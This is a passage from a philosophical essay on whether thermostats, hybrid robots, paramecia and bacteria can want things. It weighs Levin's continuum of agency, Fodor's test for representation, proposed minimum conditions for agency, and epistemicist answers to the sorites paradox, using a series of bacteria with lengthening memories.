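We know the rule for the thermostat, but nobody has produced an agreed rule for preferences. Levin points out that biologists cannot agree on whether fish, single cells or mitochondria really care about anything. We would expect this disagreement if there were no line, but also if the line were hidden, as epistemicists believe, or if the biologists meant different things by "care". A long and careful search that found no line would be stronger evidence that none exists. Levin's percentages are illustrations, and he gives no measurements of preference at any point between them.

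Levin also draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In one passage he says that we can't tell whether a hybrid is an agent, which would make hybrids borderline cases. But his general view is that agency comes in degrees and that even very simple systems have some, so a hybrid is an agent to some extent. Borderline cases alone do not support this general view. A man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald", but it doesn't follow that a man with a full head of hair is slightly bald.

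### What a percentage of living cells measures

The percentage of living cells probably doesn't determine whether something has preferences. Someone who has had both legs replaced with artificial ones has less living tissue than before but wants a warm room just as much. A robot padded with living skin might be mostly alive by weight and have no more preferences than C1, while a much smaller amount of brain tissue might control everything another robot does.

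Levin holds that no material is privileged and that neither a system's composition nor its origin reliably shows how much agency it has. If he is right, a system could go from 5 to 95 percent living cells without its preferences changing.

The series is better understood as a challenge to people who think that living tissue matters. Levin's target is the view that only evolved, biological creatures have real motivation and that software merely imitates it. Someone with this view should be able to say something about a robot with neurons on board. They could reasonably reply that the cells' function matters rather than their number, but this reply gives up the simple contrast between living things and machines.

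Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, a paper with Levin among its co-authors, propose a measure that could support this reply. They define agency by how much a system's actions matter to its own survival. Let V be the system's viability, meaning its distance from breakdown, and let π be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Its expected viability over a period T is

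J(π) = E[ ∫ V dt ], taken from 0 to T,

and its agency is the size of the change in J when the policy changes, |∂J/∂π|. An animal that stops looking for food soon dies, so its agency is high. Most machines can be paused, copied or restarted without loss, so theirs is low.

We can't get this number by counting cells. If a technician feeds a dish of neurons no matter what its robot does, the neurons' choices make almost no difference to whether they survive. C1 to C7 would all score close to zero too, because a thermostat does not break down when the room gets cold. By this measure, the gap before the householder matters far more than the improvements from C1 to C7. But survival is an imperfect guide to wanting, since a hunger striker may risk death for something they badly want.

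It is also unclear whether engineers can build all the intermediates. According to Closer To Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin verified in July 2026, any degree of combination of evolved and engineered material produces a viable being. Solé and his co-authors are more cautious. They placed known systems on maps of cognition and found clusters separated by large gaps, even with hybrids included. They describe robots controlled by living neurons as fragile and hard to scale up, and note that adding engineered genetic parts to a cell can cause unexpected or lethal responses.

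A sharp boundary could lie in one of those gaps, with no creature near it on either side. But the maps can't show that one does, because they place systems only relative to one another, with no measured distances. Solé and colleagues also attribute much of the empty space to the fact that some possible systems happen not to have evolved or been built.

### Why thermostats gain goals and people don't lose them

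Even a perfectly smooth series would not settle whether thermostats have preferences or people lack them, since a tolerance premise works equally well from either end. Levin starts from people, which is sensible because we are surer that we have preferences than that thermostats lack them. But the series is also consistent with people having preferences, thermostats having none, and the boundary between them being vague.

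Levin rejects this because he thinks true goals must have evolved from primitive, minimal versions of themselves. Evolution does require precursors, but a precursor is not always a minimal version of what it leads to. Latin, for example, changed into Italian so gradually that no Latin-speaking parents raised an Italian-speaking child, but the Latin Cicero spoke was not a minimal version of Italian.

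Levin calls simple homeostatic circuits a candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. Hydrogen is the simplest atom, but it consists of a proton and an electron, neither of which is an atom. Likewise, if homeostatic circuits are the simplest things with goals, then something just below them has none, and there is a line after all. Levin seems to accept such a line in an interview with Thought Economics, where he says that the simplest mechanisms in cybernetics are not even capable of homeostasis and that nothing at that level knows anything, while goals appear at higher levels. In the 2022 paper, however, he finds a minimal goal-directedness throughout physics and suggests that even single particles may have some.

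The first of these positions puts a boundary between the timer, C0, and the thermostat, C1, but Levin's method of building intermediates works there too. As with the memory in C3, the first step can be tiny, such as a timer that burns for an extra 0.06 seconds for each degree the room is too cold. It is hard to believe that goals begin there, so Levin must either accept a vague boundary or attribute goals to the timer as well.

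Levin's definition of a goal gives better support than his series of hybrids for the claim that a thermostat has goals. In the cybernetic sense he adopts, a system pursues a goal if it uses energy to reach some state from different starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat connected to a furnace meets this definition, with no need for hybrids or ancestors. But the definition only describes feedback control, so it doesn't settle whether feedback control amounts to wanting.

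Levin would say there is no further question. He compares using one word for both kinds of goal to Newton's use of one word for what makes objects fall and what holds the moon in its orbit. Newton would have lost a powerful unification if he had invented a separate word for the moon. But he justified the single word with a law that predicted both motions. Control theory does cover some of what thermostats and people have in common, such as overshooting a target. It has yet to explain why somebody wants to be a doctor, so using one word for both kinds of goal is not yet fully justified.

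### Who carries the burden of proof

In the same interview, Levin calls a continuum "the null hypothesis". We all start as a small blob of chemicals and end up talking about our hopes and dreams, so he thinks anyone who believes in a sharp category has to argue for it. In the 2022 paper, he asks defenders of sudden transitions in consciousness to name the indivisible bodily change that makes the difference.

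Davoody Beni and Pietarinen (2026), in *TAMING of the abrupt emergence*, rebuild the continuity argument from Levin's work and defend smooth gradualism about how consciousness arose. The psychologist Max Velmans more bluntly puts the burden on those who reject gradualism. When Arthur Reber proposed that consciousness began in cells with flexible walls and the ability to move, Velmans replied that every theory with a sudden beginning requires a "miracle". He suggests treating consciousness as basic instead, like matter and energy.

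Wanting could have begun suddenly without a miracle. If wanting requires the ability to learn, for example, then the first creature that could learn was the first that could want anything, and an ordinary mutation might have given it that ability. Someone who holds this view doesn't have to explain how something came from nothing, but still has to explain why wanting requires learning.

Embryos and evolution give us good reason to expect gradual changes in bodies. But Levin needs a stronger conclusion, since a gradual change can still cross a sharp line or start from zero. Calling continuity the null hypothesis doesn't help either. Researchers test a null hypothesis and may reject it, and failing to reject it is evidence for it only if the test could have detected a difference.

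Many scientists follow Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not explain behaviour by higher mental capacities when simpler ones will do. Levin objects that this rule guards against seeing minds where there are none, but not against missing minds that exist, and he thinks the second error has greatly harmed medicine, engineering and ethics. That may be a good reason to run more experiments on cells, but it does not justify believing, before the results are in, that the cells have preferences.

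Someone who says that wanting begins with nervous systems needs to justify that claim, and so does someone who says that thermostats have goals in the same sense as people.

Defenders of thresholds have offered several reasons. Solé and colleagues list movement, nervous systems, the manipulation of symbols and intentional states among the features that such views require for real cognition. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, a restatement from 2025, reply to three critics in particular:

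- Fred Adams thinks that cognition requires states that represent things, represent them under one aspect rather than another, and can be wrong. A person may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the shoplifter, though the mayor is the shoplifter.
- Carrie Figdor argues that biological functions depend on the evolutionary history of the parts that carry them out, so we can't freely transfer words such as "memory" from one lineage to another.
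- Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning in single-celled organisms and found that some of the evidence for associative learning was limited or had failed to replicate.

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue against Adams by describing flatworms whose cells hold an electrical pattern specifying how many heads to grow after an injury. Researchers can alter the pattern with a drug. The worm keeps its one head and looks normal, but if someone cuts it, the fragment grows two heads. The pattern therefore represents something that is not yet the case, and they add that such systems can make errors.

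This result is striking, but a thermostat set to 70 in a room at 60 also stores a state that does not yet exist, and McCarthy's candle can make it misread the room's temperature. Adams's condition about aspects is harder to meet, and the flatworm comes less close to meeting it. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede to Loy and colleagues that these experiments are difficult and say that the field benefits from such corrections.

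Levin writes that TAME is compatible with the discovery of sharp phase transitions in consciousness, and suggests that a patient with an advanced brain implant might one day experience one and convince others that it happened. Yet he also says that TAME rules out any view on which consciousness stops at a sharp line. The two statements are consistent if he means that consciousness can jump between levels but never from none to some. But he calls it an open question whether the scale has a true zero, so he is not entitled to rule out a jump from zero in advance.

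### An experiment in place of a yes-or-no question

Levin proposes finding out by experiment which way of dealing with a system works best, instead of asking whether it has true preferences. This is a variant of Dennett's intentional stance that aims at control as well as prediction. Levin ranks systems by "persuadability", that is, by the kind of tool that most efficiently changes what they do.

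A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but we don't say it knows which to do, because basic thermodynamics explains its behavior at least as well as any theory of what it knows. Newton's laws are not enough to predict where a mouse on a hill will go, so we also need a model of where it is trying to go. Levin's best example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer could try to read and control the right neurons, but nobody will manage that in our lifetimes. A trainer can reward the pigeon for correct answers without knowing anything about its brain.

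The same method gives sensible results for the controllers. To keep a house warm with C0, someone has to rewrite the schedule whenever the weather changes. With C1, they turn a dial. C4 can learn from its own results, and C7 accepts requests in words. The Noema essay *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* says it is too early to place any given AI on the spectrum. But we can already compare the tools that work on C7 with those that work on C1.

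The method has also produced new research. Because Levin was willing to treat gene networks as possible learners, he could take seriously computer models in which they learn associations, and could propose timing drug doses to exploit their memory. This is an advantage over arguing about definitions. But, as with Dennett's stance, the answers may depend on the observer. Chis-Ciure and Levin say openly that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools work on it, relative to an observer, so finding the best tool for a thermostat does not necessarily settle whether it wants anything.

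Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a number for how well a system solves a problem:

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the system's own search)

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means a tenfold gain in efficiency. An amoeba wandering at random would need an estimated 17,500 seconds to reach food ten cell lengths away. A real amoeba following a chemical gradient takes about 100 seconds, so its K is a little over 2.

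For flatworms, Chis-Ciure and Levin use an experiment with barium chloride, which destroys the worms' heads. Within 37 days the worms grow new heads that tolerate it, after changing the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the solution needed the right combination of ten of those genes, and that 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which gives a K of about 21. They acknowledge that this figure depends heavily on the imagined blind search. Evolution may also have given the worms an advantage over random guessing.

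Someone also has to specify the goal before calculating K. If we chose "the room is at 70 degrees", we could work out how much faster C1 gets there than a furnace that switches on and off at random. C1 would do very badly if we chose "the room is at 50 degrees" instead. Comparing the results would show which target C1 is good at reaching, which we could also learn by reading the dial.

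## Fodor's paramecium: stopping the series at one decisive difference

Dennett and Levin avoid absurd conclusions by crediting the thermostat with a little of what people have, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to credit it with none. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he argued that people have one ability that thermostats and paramecia (single-celled organisms that live in water) lack, and that this ability separates creatures that represent the world from things that only react to it.

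Fodor was writing about representation, but his theory of mind ties it closely to wanting. He held that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner "language of thought". As Rey (2018) explains in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, Fodor treated both belief and preference as relations to such sentences. On this view, a householder who wants the room to be warm has an inner sentence that means the room is warm, and stands in the wanting relation to it. So if a paramecium has no representations, it has no wants either. But a creature might have many representations and still want nothing.

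### The slope down to paper clips

Fodor was answering the objection that if we explain what people do by their mental representations, nothing stops us from explaining a paramecium's behaviour the same way, and then a thermostat's. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, extends this objection to his theory as far as paper clips. Without a principled distinction, we would have no good reason to deny that they have representations too.

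Dennett can easily deny that a paper clip has beliefs, for the same reason he denies that his lectern does: talking about its beliefs predicts nothing we didn't already know. Fodor could not use this answer. He thought representations were real states inside a creature, whether or not mentioning them helps anyone, so he needed a difference between the creatures themselves.

### Crumpled shirts and bright lights

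Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, sets out Fodor's answer in detail. Fodor starts by calling a property "nomic" if things fall under a law of nature because they have it, and "nonnomic" if they don't. Light intensity is nomic, while being a left shoe is nonnomic, because the many laws left shoes obey apply to them because of their weight or chemical composition, not because they are left shoes.

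Fodor's main example of a nonnomic property is being a crumpled shirt. Shirts come in many materials and crumple in many ways, so crumpled shirts needn't share any physical feature that could appear in a law. Yet people sometimes do things because a shirt is crumpled. Suppose Fred sees a crumpled shirt and irons it. No law connects crumpled shirts with ironing, so how can the shirt's being crumpled help explain what Fred does?

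Fodor's solution is to put a representation in the middle:

physical properties of the shirt → sensory states → "that is a crumpled shirt" → ironing

The light from the shirt has nomic properties, which produce sensory states in Fred according to laws. Fred uses those states as premises to infer that the thing is a crumpled shirt. Another law can then connect this thought, together with his other mental states, to his ironing the shirt. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar argument about someone who sees a car accident and calls for help. Accidents have no common physical make-up either, but people who think they have seen one behave in fairly predictable ways.

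A paramecium that swims away from bright light needs no such middle step. Light intensity is nomic, so a law can connect it directly to the swimming. Fodor speculated that everything paramecia and thermostats do is like this, and concluded that they have no representations. As Campbell sums up the resulting test, a creature has representations if and only if it can respond selectively to nonnomic properties.

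### Denying one premise

Fodor's reply differs in kind from the standard replies to the sorites. If, in a numbered series from a thermostat to a person, member j responds only to nomic properties and member j+1 also responds to a nonnomic one, then by Fodor's test member j has no representations and member j+1 does. The conditional "if member j has no representations, neither does member j+1" is therefore false, and so is the tolerance premise. The sorites argument is still valid, but it is unsound.

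Fodor's reply doesn't depend on a theory of vagueness. We would use physics to answer someone who argued that cooling water by a tenth of a degree never turns it into ice, and so water stays liquid however cold it gets. Fodor likewise uses a theory of what representation is for to identify which step to reject. An epistemicist also thinks that one step is false, but says that nobody can know which.

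The same strategy works with other candidates for the decisive step. One is learning from consequences. Garson and Papineau (2019) report in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that some philosophers treat this learning as a form of selection that lets a creature represent things its ancestors never met. Another candidate is a creature's ability to represent a goal independently of its present situation, as when someone who has just eaten plans tomorrow's dinner.

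Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, proposes a more demanding criterion than Fodor's. Many mental processes, including the early stages of vision, cannot use most of what a person knows. Knoll argues that we can explain many of these as computation without mentioning what their states are about, and that we need to mention it only when a process is "isotropic", meaning roughly that anything the creature knows could lead it to revise the result. The claim concerns when representation explains something, and Knoll allows that a state may be about something even when that explains nothing.

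A theorist who offers only a necessary condition for wanting has done less than Fodor. If wanting requires learning, then C0 to C3 want nothing, but C4, the first device that learns, may still want nothing either. To say which conditional is false, we also need a reason to think that C4 wants something.

### Telling the sun from a bright light

Soon after Fodor published his test, Silvers offered counterexamples and concluded that Fodor's arguments were provocative but inconclusive. This means Fodor had not established where the line between people and paramecia falls, though there may still be one.

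Campbell mainly worries about how to tell when a creature is responding to a nonnomic property. Paramecia usually swim away from the sun. Being the sun is nonnomic, since another star with the same mass and output would affect the solar system in the same way. Campbell asks why we shouldn't say that paramecia recognise the sun and mistake a bright lamp for it.

Fodor admitted that he had no criteria for separating such cases, "on account of there not being any". He suggested three signs that a creature is responding to a nonnomic property:

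- It says so. Fred says "that's a crumpled shirt", not "that's a pattern of light and shade".
- Its behaviour matches the nonnomic property better than it matches any set of physical properties. Fred irons crumpled shirts of all kinds, in all sorts of light.
- Other creatures in the same position behave differently, because how a creature responds depends on what it knows.

Paramecia show none of these signs. They don't talk, their movements follow the intensity of the light more closely than the presence of the sun, and they all react alike.

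Campbell objects that Fodor's test is circular. In Fodor's account, physical properties cause Fred's behaviour whether or not Fred is responding to the shirt as a shirt. The only difference is that when Fred responds to it as a shirt, the last inner state before the behaviour is a representation. So we would have to know whether Fred has representations before we could use the test to find out.

I think this is too pessimistic about the second sign: 

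an experimenter can shade the sun, switch on a lamp and see which of the two the paramecia avoid, without assuming anything about representations. Campbell could still say that the paramecia take the lamp for the sun, but that adds a mistake to the story and explains nothing extra.

Another of Campbell's objections is harder to answer. Suppose Fred sees a Hollywood stunt, takes it for a real accident and calls for help. He thinks and acts as he would after a real accident, so he calls because he represented the event as an accident. But if "responding to a nonnomic property" just means representing something as having that property, Fodor's test becomes trivial, because it reduces to the claim that creatures have representations if they represent things.

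According to Ryder (2006) in *On thinking of kinds*, Fodor had changed his mind about the example by 1991 and counted even being a crumpled shirt as nomic. Ryder asks why being gold in good light isn't then nomic too, and doubts that anyone can draw the distinction in a principled way. If being a crumpled shirt is nomic, like light intensity, Fred's ironing no longer distinguishes people from paramecia.

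### A sorites about open windows

Even if we accept Fodor's distinction, a creature might gradually come to respond to a nonnomic property. For example, a radiator valve could stop heating when the temperature drops suddenly, because a sudden drop usually means somebody has opened a window. Being an open window is much like being a crumpled shirt, in that no law is about open windows as such. The window may be a skylight or a sash, wide open or just ajar.

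The simple valve responds only to falling temperature, which is a nomic property. An engineer could improve it by comparing the drop with the temperature outside, adding a humidity sensor, detecting street noise and discounting draughts from the front door. After enough of these additions, the valve's behaviour would match the presence of open windows better than it matched any one reading, which is Fodor's second sign. Yet no single addition seems to turn a device that reacts to air into one that responds to open windows, so the tolerance premise applies to "responds to open windows" just as it did to "wants".

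Fodor could reply that his signs are only evidence. A smudged fingerprint may leave it unclear who touched a glass, but that doesn't make it vague whether a particular person did. Similarly, the valve either contains a symbol that means "open window" or it doesn't, however hard it is to tell.

This moves the line to having a language of thought, which may also come in degrees. Fodor argued that thoughts recombine. In Rey's example, someone who can think "I'll leave if he speaks" can also think "I'll speak if he leaves". An engineer could build a controller with two symbols and one way to combine them, then add more of each, one at a time. It is not obvious how many of each the controller would need before it had a language of thought.

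People who take Fodor's approach seriously also draw the line in different places. Rey thinks birds, bees, spiders and even ants very likely have some language of thought. Knoll, whose dissertation Rey supervised, discusses the desert ant *Cataglyphis* alongside bacteria and slime moulds as a case of computation without representation. The two views may be compatible, since Knoll is asking what an explanation of the ant's behaviour requires.

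### Minimum requirements for an agent

More recent writers have tried to set a minimum for agency rather than for representation. Agency and wanting may differ, but anyone who thinks that only agents want things can use such a minimum to stop the series.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes according to how they turn an input I into an output R at time t. In a Class I system, the output is the input made larger or smaller, plus some random noise ε:

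R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The multiplier α may drift over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows α can therefore work back from the output to the input, apart from the noise. A Class II system applies a fixed rule T, which may involve memory and may lose information about the input:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

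They list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although engineers use both names for the same kind of device. C1 fits Class II better, because we can't tell from the furnace being on whether the room is at 60 degrees or 65, and the dead band gives the device one bit of memory. Either way, C1 doesn't reach Class III. Neither does C3, which stores past error but always uses it in the same way. C4, which adjusts its own settings, is the first device in the series to qualify for Class III.

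We can approach this line in tiny steps too. Suppose C4 adjusts k, the number that determines how strongly it reacts to past error, after each cycle. If the adjustment is always zero, the device is no different from C3. If it is one part in a billion, the rule does change and the device is in Class III, but the difference would probably go unnoticed for as long as the house stood. The boundary is sharp, at zero, but it is hard to see why crossing it by so little should matter to whether something could be an agent.

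It is also unclear what counts as changing the rule. We could treat k as another number that C4 stores, and write a larger rule that covers both heating the room and updating k. That larger rule never changes, so C4 would be back in Class II. To prevent this, Kagan and colleagues need a principled way to separate a system's memory from its rule.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a different minimum, with always-present personal assistants in mind. An agent must have five elements, each "at least in part":

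- perception, which supplies the situation;
- intent, which holds what the system is committed to;
- "affective-conative inference", which weighs what matters here and now;
- constraint, which sets what the system may do;
- feedback, which revises the others in light of what happens.

Ferreira's example is an assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The signals themselves don't determine which should come first. If the assistant interrupts three times or leads with the wrong one, it has failed to judge what matters, even though it noticed every signal.

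Ferreira points out that feedback explains how a system pursues a target once the target is active, but not how one target comes to matter more than another. C1 has a sensor and feedback, and its set point might be taken for an intent. But C1 has only one target and nothing to weigh it against, so it doesn't meet the minimum.

The sorites argument can be run again on the words "at least in part." Suppose C6 scores its heating schedules by warmth alone, and an engineer adds the price of gas to the score. If price has a very small weight, it will hardly ever change which schedule scores highest. If any weight above zero is enough for the controller to weigh what matters "in part," the line is sharp but falls at a trivial change. If the weight has to be large enough to matter, then "large enough" is vague. Ferreira's claim that agency above the minimum is a matter of degree doesn't address this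 difficulty, which is about the minimum itself.

A criterion can still be useful even if a new sorites arises within it. C0 has no sensor and clearly fails Ferreira's test, however we treat faint preferences about the price of gas. Anyone who accepts the test can reject the claim that the timer is an agent without first solving the sorites paradox. But they will still need an account of vagueness, such as epistemicism, supervaluationism or degree theory, for borderline devices.

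### Many discontinuities instead of one

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman questioned the search for a single decisive step. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he proposed studying people, animals and machines together as "behaving systems". He rejected the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). He also denied that possible minds form a continuum, because there are "many discontinuities" among them.

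Sloman's view is an alternative to both Fodor's and Levin's, since it lets us give up a single great divide without accepting that everything shades smoothly into everything else. It also makes the disagreement between Kagan and colleagues and Ferreira less surprising. A device that changes its own rules differs from one that doesn't, and a device that weighs several aims differs from one with a single target, but neither difference need be the boundary of the mind.

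Some additions to the controller series do look like discontinuities. A controller that considers only one heating schedule has nothing to compare it with, but once it considers two, it can reject one in favour of the other. Because there is no number of schedules between one and two, the ability to choose begins at a definite point, even though the search can then grow gradually to thousands of schedules. Software often changes abruptly in this way, since half of a search routine usually does nothing.

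The tolerance premise is therefore false for a precise description such as "compares at least two schedules", and we can point to the step where it fails. "Wants" is harder because nobody has shown which of these divisions it follows, or whether it follows any single one. A controller that compares two schedules but never learns has crossed one division but not another, so we could know everything about how it works and still disagree about whether it wants the room to be warm.

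## A bacterium with a memory: epistemicism and the hidden line

Epistemicists hold that the word "wants" has an exact boundary, even if nobody can show where among the controllers it falls. Their view is easiest to examine on a series that varies only one thing. We can build one from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which uses a short memory to find food, by imagining that memory getting a little longer at each step.

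### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. According to *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical run lasts about one second where food is evenly spread, and tumbles are almost instantaneous. The cell can't turn toward food, but its tumbling rate depends on what it has just swum through. It tumbles less often if the concentration of food has been rising and more often if the concentration has been falling, so its random path drifts toward the food.

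Mayo and Soto (2025) explain in *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects* that the cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time. Receptors on its surface detect the food, and the more they detect, the less active a protein called CheA becomes. CheA promotes tumbling, so less activity means longer runs. An enzyme called CheR attaches chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. These changes are slow, so the number of tags reflects the concentration some time ago, and CheA's activity depends on how the present concentration compares with that earlier one.

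*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes these tags as a molecular memory and explains how they make the cell adapt. If food becomes more plentiful and stays that way, the cell tumbles less at first but then returns to its earlier rate. It does so because CheA also activates CheB, so the activity of the pathway controls the memory. In a simplified form, with a for CheA's activity and a₀ for its resting level:

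rate of change of methylation = k × (a₀ − a)

Methylation stops changing only when a equals a₀, whatever the concentration of food. Until then it keeps adding up the error, which engineers call integral feedback. C3 does much the same when it adds a little to its burning time after every cycle that ends too cold.

The memory lasts for tens of seconds, far longer than a run. Mayo and Soto use a "memory length" of 500 micrometres, the distance a cell would cover while the memory lasts if it swam straight. At the swimming speed they use, 27 micrometres per second, that would take about 18.5 seconds.

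*E. coli*'s set point is a level of CheA activity, and therefore a rate of tumbling, rather than an amount of food. Over a certain range of concentrations, the cell should respond the same way if we multiply every concentration by the same number. If every set point were a want, *E. coli* would want to tumble about once a second. People who say that it wants food judge by where it ends up, which is a different kind of evidence from the setting on a thermostat's dial.

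### Lengthening the memory

To get a series, imagine a simpler bacterium that compares the concentration c now with the concentration T seconds ago:

tumbles per second = 1 − g × [c(now) − c(T seconds ago)]

Here g is a small positive number that measures how strongly the bacterium reacts. If T is zero, the bracket is always zero and the bacterium tumbles once a second wherever it is, so it gets closer to food only by luck. We can lengthen T by a tenth of a second at a time until it reaches 30 seconds. At 27 micrometres per second, each step lets the bacterium compare places at most 2.7 micrometres further apart, roughly the length of its body. Bacterium 31 has a memory of 3.1 seconds, bacterium 32 a memory of 3.2 seconds, and so on up to bacterium 300.

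Suppose bacterium 0 wants nothing and bacterium 300 wants food. Many people would deny the second claim. They can extend the series by adding whatever they think is missing until they reach a hungry dog. Everything below will apply to the longer series, with different numbers.

Wanting might begin with any memory at all, since a bacterium with no memory can't climb toward food. A theory of wanting might justify drawing the line there, as Fodor tried to justify his. But a memory of a billionth of a second would then be enough for wanting, so the line would fall at a trivial change, as Kagan and colleagues' line did.

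Longer memories aren't always better, either. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) works out how a cell can best use readings that vary by chance as food molecules arrive. A longer memory averages out more of this noise but also mixes in readings from before the cell last changed direction, so the clearer the signal, the shorter the ideal memory. Three seconds might therefore be too long in one pond and too short in another, which makes it hard to see why wanting should begin at any particular number of seconds.

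### One false premise

An epistemicist replies that wanting begins at some particular memory length, whether or not we can see why. Let W(n) mean "bacterium n wants food". Epistemicists keep classical logic, so they accept the line-drawing argument from ¬W(0) and W(300). If a longer memory never takes wanting away, exactly one of the 300 conditionals in the sorites argument is false, and nobody can identify which one.

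The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to the Stoic Chrysippus in the third century BC. Its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), and Roy Sorensen. Everett's *Vague Disagreements and the Sorites Paradox* quotes Sorensen's 2001 complaint that the basic argument for boundaries is simple and sound, yet fewer than 10 percent of experts accept it.

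Williamson also argues that denying a sharp boundary leads to a contradiction. Suppose "bacterium 31 wants food" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if and only if bacterium 31 wants food, so since it isn't true, bacterium 31 doesn't want food. It is false if and only if bacterium 31 doesn't want food, so since it isn't false, it is not the case that bacterium 31 doesn't want food. These two conclusions contradict each other.

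Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, thinks this misdescribes borderline cases. In his view, calling something borderline means that nothing has yet decided between the two answers, so both remain open and two competent people can disagree without either being mistaken. Wright imagines a hiring committee that agrees to interview Jones and to reject anyone without a PhD, then adjourns. The committee hasn't said that Dr Smith will get an interview, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that she won't.

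Another of Sorensen's arguments applies to the memory series. Suppose two identical bacteria have memories that grow at the same steady rate, but one bacterium's memory starts growing a moment earlier. It seems that this bacterium must also start wanting food earlier. If so, at some moment it wants food and the other doesn't, even though their memories are almost the same length. We can make the head start as short as we like, so "wants" must have an exact boundary.

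Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. If water begins to evaporate from one bowl before another, and at the same rate, the first bowl will be empty first, because "contains no water" is precise. "Wants food" may not be precise. An epistemicist will say that it is, and so will reject Wright's reply, but the original argument can persuade only people who already believe in sharp boundaries.

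### Why nobody can find the line

If there is a line, epistemicists need to explain why we can't find it. Williamson answers that knowledge needs a margin for error. Wright illustrates this with a row of garden canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Someone judging by eye might correctly say that a cane just under six feet is less than six feet long. But she would have said the same about the next cane, which is six feet long, so she was right by luck and didn't know.

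For the bacteria, the principle is that we know that bacterium n wants food only if bacterium n−1 wants food too. With K for "we know that":

K W(n) → W(n−1)

Suppose the line falls between bacterium 31, which wants nothing, and bacterium 32, which wants food. To know that it falls there, we would have to know that bacterium 32 wants food. By the margin principle, bacterium 31 would then have to want food as well, and it doesn't. So we can't know that the line falls there, and the same reasoning applies wherever else it might fall.

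This also explains why each premise of the sorites seems true. The tolerance premise, run downward, is that if bacterium n wants food, so does bacterium n−1. It fails only for bacteria 32 and 31, a pair we can't check. The margin principle differs only in adding the word "know", and it never fails: if we are in a position to know that bacterium n wants food, then bacterium n−1 does too. So every pair we can check supports the tolerance premise.

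The margin principle doesn't produce a sorites of its own, as Williamson points out in a remark recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*. If we know that bacterium 200 wants food, the principle implies that bacterium 199 does too. To reach bacterium 198, we would have to *know* that bacterium 199 wants food, and the principle doesn't guarantee that.

Probability also helps explain the appeal of the premises. If the line is equally likely to fall at any of the 300 steps, each conditional has a 99.7 percent chance of being true, so it is sensible to accept any one of them but not all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a series of bets. Someone who bets at each step that the line does not fall there is certain to lose one bet, even if nobody can ever say which.

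This derivation is too simple, as Dorr (2005) explains in the handout *Williamson on Epistemicism*. A margin for error normally concerns how things could easily have been. The cane, for example, could easily have been a little longer. But bacterium 32 has a memory of 3.2 seconds by definition, and if a bacterium built exactly like that wants food, it presumably does so in every possible situation. Bacterium 31 is a different bacterium, so it doesn't show a way our belief about bacterium 32 could have been wrong.

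Williamson therefore looks for the possible error in our language. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he compares "bald" with an imaginary word, "bald*", which has a slightly stricter standard. If speakers had used "bald" very slightly differently, it would have meant bald*, and nobody would have noticed. Likewise, if people had been a little less willing to say that simple creatures want things, "wants" might have had its boundary at 3.3 seconds. We would still have said "bacterium 32 wants food", and we would have been wrong. So even if the sentence is true as we actually use it, we are right by luck.

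This version no longer depends on bacterium 32 having a different memory, but it also has critics. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) grant for most of the paper that vague words have sharp boundaries, but still find Williamson's explanation of why we don't know where those boundaries are unsatisfactory. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, Mahtani (2008) argues that margins for error don't govern every kind of inexact knowledge.

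Wright makes two further objections. First, the simple derivation doesn't explain why, in much of the series, we can't even tell where the line isn't. If the line falls between bacteria 31 and 32, then bacteria 33 and 34 both want food, and the margin principle alone doesn't show why we couldn't know that. Second, somebody who can't judge the canes by eye can use a tape measure. Williamson explains why our usual ways of applying a word won't find its boundary, but not why there couldn't be a better way. We already know the length of each bacterium's memory to a tenth of a second, but we don't know how long a memory must be for a bacterium to want food.

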